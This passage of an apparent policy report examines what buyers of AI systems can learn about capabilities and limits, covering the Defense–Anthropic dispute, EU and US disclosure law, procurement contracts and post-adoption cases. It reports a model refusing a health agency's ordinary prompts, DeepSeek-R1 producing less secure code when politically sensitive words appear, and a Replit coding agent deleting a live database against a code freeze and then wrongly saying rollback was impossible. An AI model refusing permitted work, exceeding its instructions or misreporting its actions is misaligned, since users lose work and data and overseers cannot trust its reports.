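Unexpected refusals have occurred without any such plan. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency, used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent. The agency apparently discovered only by using the model that its safeguards didn't suit the agency's work. An army that discovers the same problem during a battle may not have time to get the developer's help.

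But this is a reason to test every supplier's model for refusals. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The remaining question was whether the department could trust Anthropic in particular.

### The case for each side

A commander needs to know before an operation which tools will be available. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. If his account is correct, an officer under attack might have had to wait for a company's permission. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the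 vendor intends no sabotage. A Lawfare article that criticizes Hegseth's actions also accepts that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised concerns about vendor reliability.

The department could add that it had other safeguards. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If someone wanted to put Claude in an autonomous weapon, Directive 3000.09 would normally require tests, and an unreliable model should fail them. Officials who answer to an elected president would then decide.

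Anthropic could reply that a company shouldn't have to supply a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail, especially when failure could kill people. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose contractors and negotiate terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. The department's directive is also a weaker safeguard than a contract, because a secretary can rewrite it and a deputy can waive the reviews it requires. And if the department had no interest in either use, the restrictions would have caused it little trouble, apart from arguments about borderline cases.

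Each side has a good point. The government should settle who decides how to fight a war, but Claude's weaknesses are a matter of fact, and the developer has much of the evidence about them. The negotiation combined these issues, so the department could not easily accept the developer's warning without also accepting its restriction.

Combining disclosures about a model's reliability with negotiations over its permitted uses may also make other vendors less forthcoming. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. Those vendors' models may be no better at choosing targets. If a company loses its contracts after describing a limit, while companies that said nothing keep theirs, other vendors have a good reason to stay silent or avoid testing for limits. The department could reduce this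 problem by requiring every vendor to list in writing the military uses for which it knows or suspects its model is unreliable, and by negotiating permitted uses separately.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law about sabotage and subversion by an adversary. She thought the government's own conduct undermined its claim to fear sabotage. On March 4, a day after the date on the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". The government also later discussed working with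 Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

The case in Washington, D.C., concerned a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. An appeals court there refused in April to suspend the designation, and on September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the department, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the May hearing, Katsas had called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao had called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

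The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same lack of knowledge. Lin reasoned that opacity can't justify punishing one company if every model is a black box, but the majority in Washington found that opacity and distrust together were enough justification. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words suggest that lawmakers had other threats in mind.

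On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, but no decision had been reported by early December. In the meantime the department may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. The department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting platform. Lin's ruling against both the wider boycott and the order to civilian agencies rests on separate legal grounds.

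### What the UK Ministry of Defence asks for

British policy focuses more on evidence that a system is fit for its job. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It applies to AI the ministry buys as well as AI it builds, and covers a system's whole life, from requirements and data through testing to use and later changes. Senior officers are responsible for AI in each major part of the ministry. Project teams must assess ethical risks, and ministers decide on the most serious ones.

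Like the American directive, JSP 936 binds the ministry's own staff and applies to suppliers through their contracts. Defence Standard 00-056, a much older British rule, places more requirements directly on suppliers when a contract includes it. The contractor for a system that could endanger people must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

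The safety case for the brigade planning tool might include the claim that it won't send tanks over a bridge too weak to carry them. The supplier would have to say where the bridge data comes from, show how often the tool got a route wrong in tests, and describe the separate check that catches its mistakes. It would also have to state the conditions the claim depends on, such as maps less than a month old. An officer can check this argument for gaps, which is hard to do with a model card. If Anthropic had presented its warning about autonomous warfare this way, the department could have asked which claim failed and what evidence would change the company's mind.

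A safety case depends on what the supplier can find out about the model. An integrator that rents a commercial model may have only the developer's public card, so it must base its argument on its own tests and on limits outside the model, such as a human check on every route. The safety case may also omit capabilities that nobody requested. The planner's ability to infer a secret operation from fuel orders would appear only if someone had already identified it as a danger. Because that ability threatens secrecy more than physical safety, it might belong in a different document.

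## What European law, US state law and sector rules entitle a buyer to know

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army gains no rights from it when it buys a planning tool. For most other buyers in the EU, the Act is the main source of legal rights to information about AI, and those rights depend on who is asking. The table assumes that the benefits agency is in an EU country and buys the same document assistant.

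| Who can ask | What they can get | Article | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The model's technical documentation, including evaluation results | 53(1)(a) | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| An integrator | Enough information for a "good understanding" of the model | 53(1)(b) | Same dates |
| The buyer of a high-risk system | Instructions for use, including accuracy and limitations | 13 | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in products |
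| Someone using an ordinary chatbot | Notice that it is AI | 50 | Since August 2, 2026 |

In December 2026 the agency therefore has no right under the Act to learn how well its assistant performs. The integrator does have rights against the developer, and the agency can benefit if the integrator uses them and shares the answers.

### What a developer must give an integrator

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, sets two conditions for what developers of general-purpose models give integrators. The information must enable a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, and it must contain at least the items in Annex XII. Those items, according to the European Commission's *Annex XII*, are:

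- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy
- the release date and methods of distribution
- how the model interacts with outside hardware or software
- the versions of any relevant software
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the licence
- the technical means needed to build the model into a system, such as instructions and tools
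- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer curated it.

An engineer could use this list to connect the model to the agency's case files, but not to find out whether the model makes up figures.

The Commission has also endorsed *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. Its Model Documentation Form shows who receives each entry. Integrators should get their entries without asking, but authorities have to request theirs and give a reason.

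| Subject | Entries for integrators | Entries only for authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, model name and versions, release dates, any base model | Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash |
| Design | Architecture, types and sizes of input and output, approximate number of parameters | Main design choices, exact number of parameters |
| Distribution | Channels open to integrators, type of licence, other material available | Channels used in the EU, link to the licence |
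| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or forbidden uses, suitable systems, integration method, hardware and software | None |
| Training process | None | Main stages, reasons for key choices |
| Data | Types, sources, curation methods | How the developer obtained it, amount, subjects and languages, checks for unsuitable material and bias |
| Computing and energy | None | Training time, computation, energy use |

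Some of the entries reserved for authorities would be useful to the agency. If many claimants write in Polish, the agency would want to know how much Polish the training data contained. The hash would be better than a version number in the integrator's component record. The entries that integrators do receive can be short. The form recommends 20 words for the architecture and 200 for the intended uses, which a developer could list as just "translation" and "data analysis".

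The entry for a base model is more useful. Cursor's customers learned from outsiders that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Cursor says its training used about three times as much computing as the base model's. So if Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model under the Act, Cursor would owe the items in Annex XII to a company that built a product on it. But Annex XII doesn't mention base models. Only developers that sign the Code promise to name them, and Cursor is not on the Commission's list of signatories. A programmer who only subscribed to Cursor would not be entitled even to the items in Annex XII.

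### Evaluation results and the "good understanding"

Integrators do not automatically receive evaluation results. Article 53 requires them in the documentation for authorities, but Annex XII doesn't mention them. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has no entry for evaluation results or known limitations. According to SpringLex, an online copy of the law, developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail. That description also goes in the authorities' file.

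Integrators have the better argument that the law entitles them to some test results, because it is hard to see how they could gain a good understanding of a model's limitations without any. A developer could answer that legislators left test results out deliberately, since "results of its evaluation" appears in the paragraph about authorities but not in the one about integrators. But Annex XII is only a minimum, and the law joins its two conditions with "and", so a developer that supplies every item on the list but leaves the integrator ignorant of the model's main weaknesses has met only one of them. Even so, an integrator may not want to spend years proving this in court.

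The Code gives integrators a quicker way to get information. Developers that sign its transparency chapter promise to provide any additional information integrators request and need to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to their product. Developers must respond within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The document assistant's integrator could ask how often the model fills in figures it can't read and which instruction prevents this, both of which the developer's testers recorded. The developer could refuse to reveal trade secrets, but an error rate on faint scans is unlikely to be one.

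The integrator has to think of the question, though, and only the integrator can ask it. The Code also requires recipients of the documentation to respect its confidentiality, so an integrator may be unwilling to forward the answer. The agency can address both problems in its contract by listing the questions it wants the integrator to ask the developer and requiring permission to share the answers.

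Developers of free and open-source models don't owe integrators this documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, unless the model poses systemic risk. An integrator that builds on a small open model may have to rely on its own tests. Most large commercial developers already publish more evaluation results in their system cards than Annex XII requires.

### High-risk systems and everything else

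The European Commission's *Article 13* would help the benefits agency more than any other part of the Act. It requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that cover their intended purpose, capabilities, limitations and accuracy. The provider must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, such as faint scans; the input data the system needs, including image size; and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also cover risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which could mean disclosing some capabilities the agency did not ask for.

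These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to meet them were late. The EU postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 (Cooley, 2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, they now begin on December 2, 2027, for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and access to public benefits, and on August 2, 2028, for AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices.

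Even then, the agency may not benefit. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists certain uses that control access to essential public services as high-risk, and Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits. But the Act makes an exception for systems that only perform a preparatory task and don't profile people. The integrator could argue that a summary only prepares the caseworker's decision, and the integrator has a financial reason to assume that caseworkers also open the file. A system already on the market when the rules take effect may also be exempt, or get more time to comply, if its maker does not significantly change it.

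If the assistant does count as high-risk, two further rules help. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs. This requirement covers the model's developer, so the integrator would have a legal reason to put the question about faint scans into its contract. The agency must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, which will at least show the agency which questions about possible harms to claimants it can't answer. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until January 15, 2027.

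According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a buyer can accidentally take on the provider's duties by changing a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. If a manager at a benefits agency started using a general chatbot to rank claimants by how likely they are to qualify, the agency would owe the documentation for a system it didn't build. The original vendor would normally have to help unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, and one sentence in its terms of service may be enough to do that.

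The Act requires very little for ordinary systems. A company that rents a chatbot to answer customers' questions is entitled to a product designed to tell those customers that they are dealing with AI, but the Act does not require anyone to tell the company the chatbot's error rate. According to an undated list of answers from the European Commission, officials preparing the original proposal estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

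### Who has signed, and what the AI Office has done

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and ServiceNow. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show another way that it meets the transparency rules. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list. Meta announced before the first signatures that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). These four companies must still follow Article 53 if they sell in the EU and no exemption applies, but they have not promised to answer integrators within 14 days.

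The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrections. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

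The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. In November, Uuk writes, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

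Those priorities are sensible for an office of that size, but none of the reported questions concerns what developers tell integrators. Several civil society groups also complained in November that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations and fines where necessary.

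An integrator can try to draw the office's attention to its own case. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites integrators to report developers that withhold the required information. The office treats complaints confidentially but doesn't accept anonymous ones. The document assistant's integrator would have to consider that the developer could probably guess who had complained about faint benefit forms, and that its product would stop working if the developer ended the relationship.

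The agency can't use this channel because it doesn't build systems on the model. A separate tool takes complaints about AI systems, but according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model. National authorities supervise most others, including this assistant.

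### Model clauses for public buyers

A public body in the EU can use a contract to get much of what the Act doesn't yet give it. Procurement specialists supported by the Commission have drafted model clauses for buying AI, last updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Both are voluntary, and a buyer attaches the relevant one to its main contract.

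In the full version, the supplier must give the buyer the technical documentation as well as the instructions for use. This goes beyond the Act, under which the technical documentation for a high-risk system goes to authorities and not to the buyer. The supplier must also allow audits and help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected. The benefits agency could use these terms now, a year before Article 13 applies, and could choose the full version even if the integrator insists that its assistant is not high-risk.

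The clauses leave out payment, liability and acceptance testing, which the main contract must cover. They bind only the supplier that signs them. An integrator that never obtained the developer's test results cannot hand them over, so the agency should still ask for those results before signing.

### California, New York and Colorado

California and New York require the largest developers to publish information about severe risks, while Colorado requires developers to inform the organizations that use their systems to make important decisions.

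California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report stating the model's intended uses, its output types and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and publish a framework for managing that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk.

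A buyer can read these reports without having to request them, though developers can redact trade secrets. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the benefits agency's assistant could misread every form it handles and still fall far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The law may be most useful to a bank or power company that wants to know whether a model has dangerous cyber capabilities.

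Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, and it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The reports go to the state, not to customers, so a buyer could still learn of an incident from the news.

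Colorado's original law, passed in 2024, came much closer to what a buyer needs. It covered AI used for important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, government services and similar matters. It would have required developers to give customers documentation of a system's known limitations, the types of data used to train it, and how they evaluated its performance. Lawmakers postponed the law to June 30, 2026, and then replaced it in May with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will still have to describe intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and explain how people should use and review the output. For an agency that uses AI to help decide claims, the known limitations are the most valuable of these disclosures, though they won't include any limitation the developer never looked for.

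These laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

States can also ask vendors for information when they buy AI. California's purchasing rules already require bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer and to fill in a fact sheet about it. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to design certifications in which vendors would vouch for their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Such a certification could expose a vendor that has no safeguards, but a state benefits office would not learn from it whether the assistant skips pages.

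### Predictive tools in hospitals

Users of health-record software have the most detailed right to information in American law. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified record systems have had to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of falling. The facts include the tool's intended patients and users, cautions about unsuitable uses, how well the training data represents different groups, measures of accuracy and fairness, and the update schedule.

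This rule deals with several problems that the AI Act leaves open. The hospital, as the buyer, receives the information, which includes test results. For certain facts, such as tests by someone other than the developer, the software maker can mark the information as unavailable, which is still more useful than omitting it. The rule leaves a large gap when a hospital adds a tool from another company, because the record-software maker only has to provide a place to enter the facts, and the other company doesn't have to supply them.

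In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on software makers. Keeping 31 entries up to date for every tool costs money, and a busy doctor is unlikely to open them. But a hospital's purchasing committee needs to read them only once before it buys, and its decision affects every patient the tool scores. Without the rule, each hospital would have to negotiate for the same facts, and a small rural hospital would probably get fewer of them than a large chain.

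### Models that banks buy from vendors

Bank regulators have instead placed the duty on the buyer. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and another regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that told banks to apply the same principles to a vendor's model as to their own. Banks were to get evidence of how the vendor had developed the model, test results showing that it worked, and a clear account of its limitations. If a vendor would not reveal how the model worked, the bank was to rely more on its own tests of the outputs. Banks also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model.

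The guidance did not bind vendors, but a vendor that refused to answer would have had trouble selling to any large bank, because examiners would ask each bank for the same evidence. The benefits agency has no examiner whose demands would give vendors the same reason to answer its questions.

In April 2026 regulators replaced this guidance with a version that leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The bank in the earlier example therefore has detailed guidance for its credit-scoring formula but nothing comparable for the coding agent it is buying, which can rewrite its payment software. Separate 2023 guidance on outside suppliers still applies. It recommends contract terms on performance, audits, subcontractors and notice of incidents, but it covers suppliers of every kind and doesn't address what an AI system might be able to do beyond the job it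 was bought for.

### What a private firm has to negotiate

Suppose an American insurer buys the same document assistant to read medical claims. In most states, no AI law gives the insurer a right to know the assistant's error rate. The insurer can try to obtain the following contract terms.

| Term | What the insurer might propose | What the vendor might offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Performance warranty | No more than 10 summaries per 1,000 with a wrong figure, on the insurer's own test files | The service "as is" |
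| Disclosure warranty | The vendor has revealed every test it ran on faint scans, and every result | A statement that it knows of no material defect |
| Audit right | The insurer may test the live system and read the developer's test report | A standard security certificate |
| Incident notice | Notice within 72 hours of a serious failure at any customer with a similar setup | Notice of data breaches only |
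| Change notice | 30 days' warning of a new model or feature | The right to change the service at any time |

A warranty is a promise that a fact is true, and the buyer can claim compensation if it is false. Of the five warranties, the disclosure warranty may be the most worth seeking, because a vendor that can't guarantee an error rate may still be able to promise that it has shown the insurer everything it knows. If the vendor will only state that it knows of no material defect, the insurer should have the vendor attach to the contract a list of the tests it ran.

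The insurer's audit right depends on companies that don't sign the contract. An integrator can give the insurer access to its own offices and test logs, but not to the developer's. It can only promise to ask the developer, unless its contract with the developer already allows it to share the developer's reports.

Even a generous warranty may pay out little, because vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees paid in the previous year. If the insurer pays $60,000 a year and wrong summaries cost it $2 million, it would recover at most $60,000, or 3% of the loss. The vendor also loses little if it is wrong, so its warranty is weaker evidence of quality than it looks. The insurer could ask for a higher limit that applies only if the vendor hid a test result, which should cost an honest vendor little.

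How much of this the insurer gets depends on how much the vendor wants its business. A customer that provides a tenth of an integrator's revenue can probably rewrite the contract, but the same customer buying a subscription from a large cloud company will usually have to accept the standard terms. The 2023 banking guidance advises banks with little negotiating power to understand the remaining risks and consider whether the contract is still acceptable. For the insurer, this could mean giving the assistant fewer files, checking every summary, or choosing a smaller vendor that answers questions.

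Small buyers can also purchase through a group, as hospitals and cities do, or rely on a regulator to require the contract terms they need. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. Insurers too small for the EU's main insurance rules are exempt. For a service that supports a critical or important function, the required terms include precise performance targets, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and rights to inspect and audit the supplier. An insurer covered by the Act must choose the performance targets itself, but it can't lawfully buy such a service from a cloud company that refuses the required terms.

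## Cases in which capabilities or failures surfaced after adoption

A capability or failure surfaces after adoption when an organization starts using a system built elsewhere and only then learns something important about what the system can or can't do. Cursor's undisclosed base model and the chatbot that came with GSA's maintenance software are both examples. The dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic is not, because the department knew about both restrictions from the start.

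### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in a hospital have it. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose health-record software is common in US hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. The first version multiplied facts about the patient by fixed weights and added the results. Each hospital chose the score at which the software would alert its staff.

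Epic's documents listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score from the model than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis software. Fierce Healthcare reports that they reviewed about 38,500 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested, the software raised alerts on 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

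It flagged about 6,900 stays. About 840 of those patients had sepsis and 6,100 didn't. Another 1,700 patients had sepsis but never triggered an alert. Only 12% of alerts were correct because sepsis was rare, occurring in about 7% of stays. Most of the benefits agency's forgery flags were wrong for the same reason, since forgery was also rare.

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap between the two AUCs to definitions. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the score jumps at 12:15, the jump partly reflects the order and gives the doctor no new information. The Michigan researchers excluded scores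 produced after a clinician had intervened, so they measured what a hospital buying an early warning needed to know. Singh added that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", since the two sides had measured different things.

Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning that should come before deployment and had used a low threshold better suited to a rapid response team. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases. Changing the threshold could not have raised the AUC from 0.63, because the AUC takes every possible threshold into account.

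The company also said that customers could already see the full formula, the accuracy measurements and information about training. That is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, but it means that hospitals had the vendor's documents and still didn't know how well the model would work on their own patients.

The Michigan results came about three years after the model's release. A hospital of Michigan's size could have run the model silently, computing scores without showing them to staff, and learned in about two weeks that it missed most sepsis cases. Michigan saw about eight sepsis cases a day, so two weeks would supply more than 100. If the model caught 33 of 100, the true share of cases it catches would very probably lie between 24% and 43%, which is still less than half. Someone would still have had to decide which patients really had sepsis, and a small rural hospital may not employ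 anyone who can do that analysis.

Other hospitals could not rely on Michigan's figure either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so this time the results supported the vendor's claim. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

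The results still varied a lot between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The second version also has a limit that the AUC doesn't reflect. Epic advises against relying on its score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, which a hospital with a slow night laboratory would want to know before signing a contract. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the alert caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it caught about 42% of the total.

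According to Epic, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organizations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan results.

### Pieces Technologies and the rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts clinical summaries from patients' records. The software resembles the benefits agency's document assistant more closely than Epic's model does. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same figure.

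In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, the state considered the severe rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that such claims may have broken its law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces agreed either to explain clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. It denied breaking the law (Troutman Pepper, 2024).

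Pieces complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which didn't mention the safety of its products. In a statement that Alder quotes, the company said that it had developed its own severity scale and that "there is no industry-wide risk classification system" for hallucinations in hospital summaries. That may well be true, but it gives buyers a reason to distrust the figure. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could kill the patient, yet the omission may not count as a hallucination because the software invented nothing. A hospital comparing Pieces with a rival would also have had to compare results measured on each company's own scale.

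After the settlement, the hospitals had a doubtful number and no measured one to replace it. Nobody showed that the summaries were bad, so this case is weaker evidence than the Epic case.

A hospital could have challenged the claim with arithmetic. By the rule of three, supporting a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 working years. Pieces might have had a faster method, such as an automatic check that sent doubtful summaries to doctors, but then the hospital would need to know how many errors that check missed.

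The hospital couldn't have verified the rate itself. Finding no errors in a test of 300 summaries would only have shown that the rate was below about 1%, a thousand times the advertised limit. Before buying, the hospital could have asked how many summaries people had checked, who checked them, what counted as severe, and how many errors of every kind they found. A hospital can test the last of these on a few hundred files.

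### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. Ten months later the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. The chance of a severe vulnerability rose by up to 50%, according to *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

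TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* describes how testers combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 configurations of trigger words and ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 runs. They scored the code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The flaws included passwords written into the code and careless handling of user input.

CrowdStrike also found that, in many cases, R1 coded about as well as other leading models of the time. An ordinary coding benchmark could therefore have given a buyer an accurate and favourable score without exposing this problem, because its tasks don't mention Tibet.

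CrowdStrike's 50% is a relative increase. If 20 in 100 programs had a severe flaw without the trigger words, 30 in 100 would have one with them. It is also a maximum, and maximums overstate the effect. Each configuration had 250 runs, so with a true rate of 20%, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by two or three percentage points. Among 121 configurations, the highest measured rate would be about 26% even if the trigger words had no effect, and a report could describe that as an increase of "up to 30%". If the 50% describes the worst single configuration, chance probably doesn't explain all of it, but the true effect is likely somewhat smaller.

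The cause is less clear. VentureBeat presents it as censorship that has become a security weakness, and as DeepSeek tacitly enforcing political requirements. But the tests measured code, and flaws in code don't show whether anyone intended them. Training a model to avoid certain subjects could plausibly disrupt its other behaviour when those subjects come up, without anyone at DeepSeek intending or knowing it. For a buyer, the cause matters mainly when deciding whether to trust the developer's next model, since the code is equally insecure whatever the cause.

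CrowdStrike sells protection against this sort of weakness, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the tests on the public weights. The results come from laboratory runs of one model and don't show that anyone broke into a real organization through such a flaw.

R1 refused to answer in nearly half of the politically sensitive test cases, according to VentureBeat. A programmer sees a refusal at once, but if a program runs properly and stores a password where an attacker can find it, the flaw may go unnoticed for years.

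Suppose a charity for Uyghur refugees had used R1 to build its website. It could have given the model the same coding tasks with and without a description of the charity, then checked the results with an automatic security scanner. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of vulnerable code from 20% to 30%, it would have needed about 300 runs with the description and 300 without. These would have taken little computing, but someone at the charity would first have had to suspect that its name could make the code worse. General advice to test on the buyer's own cases would have helped, since the charity's ordinary prompts would have contained the trigger.

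### Two coding agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online platform for writing and running software. He had been using the agent for nine days, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. The agent deleted a live database of business executives' contact details, even though Lemkin had told it to change nothing during a code freeze.

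The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state. The rollback worked, and he recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's own documentation, quoted by The Stack, contradicted the agent by stating that a rollback also reverses database changes.

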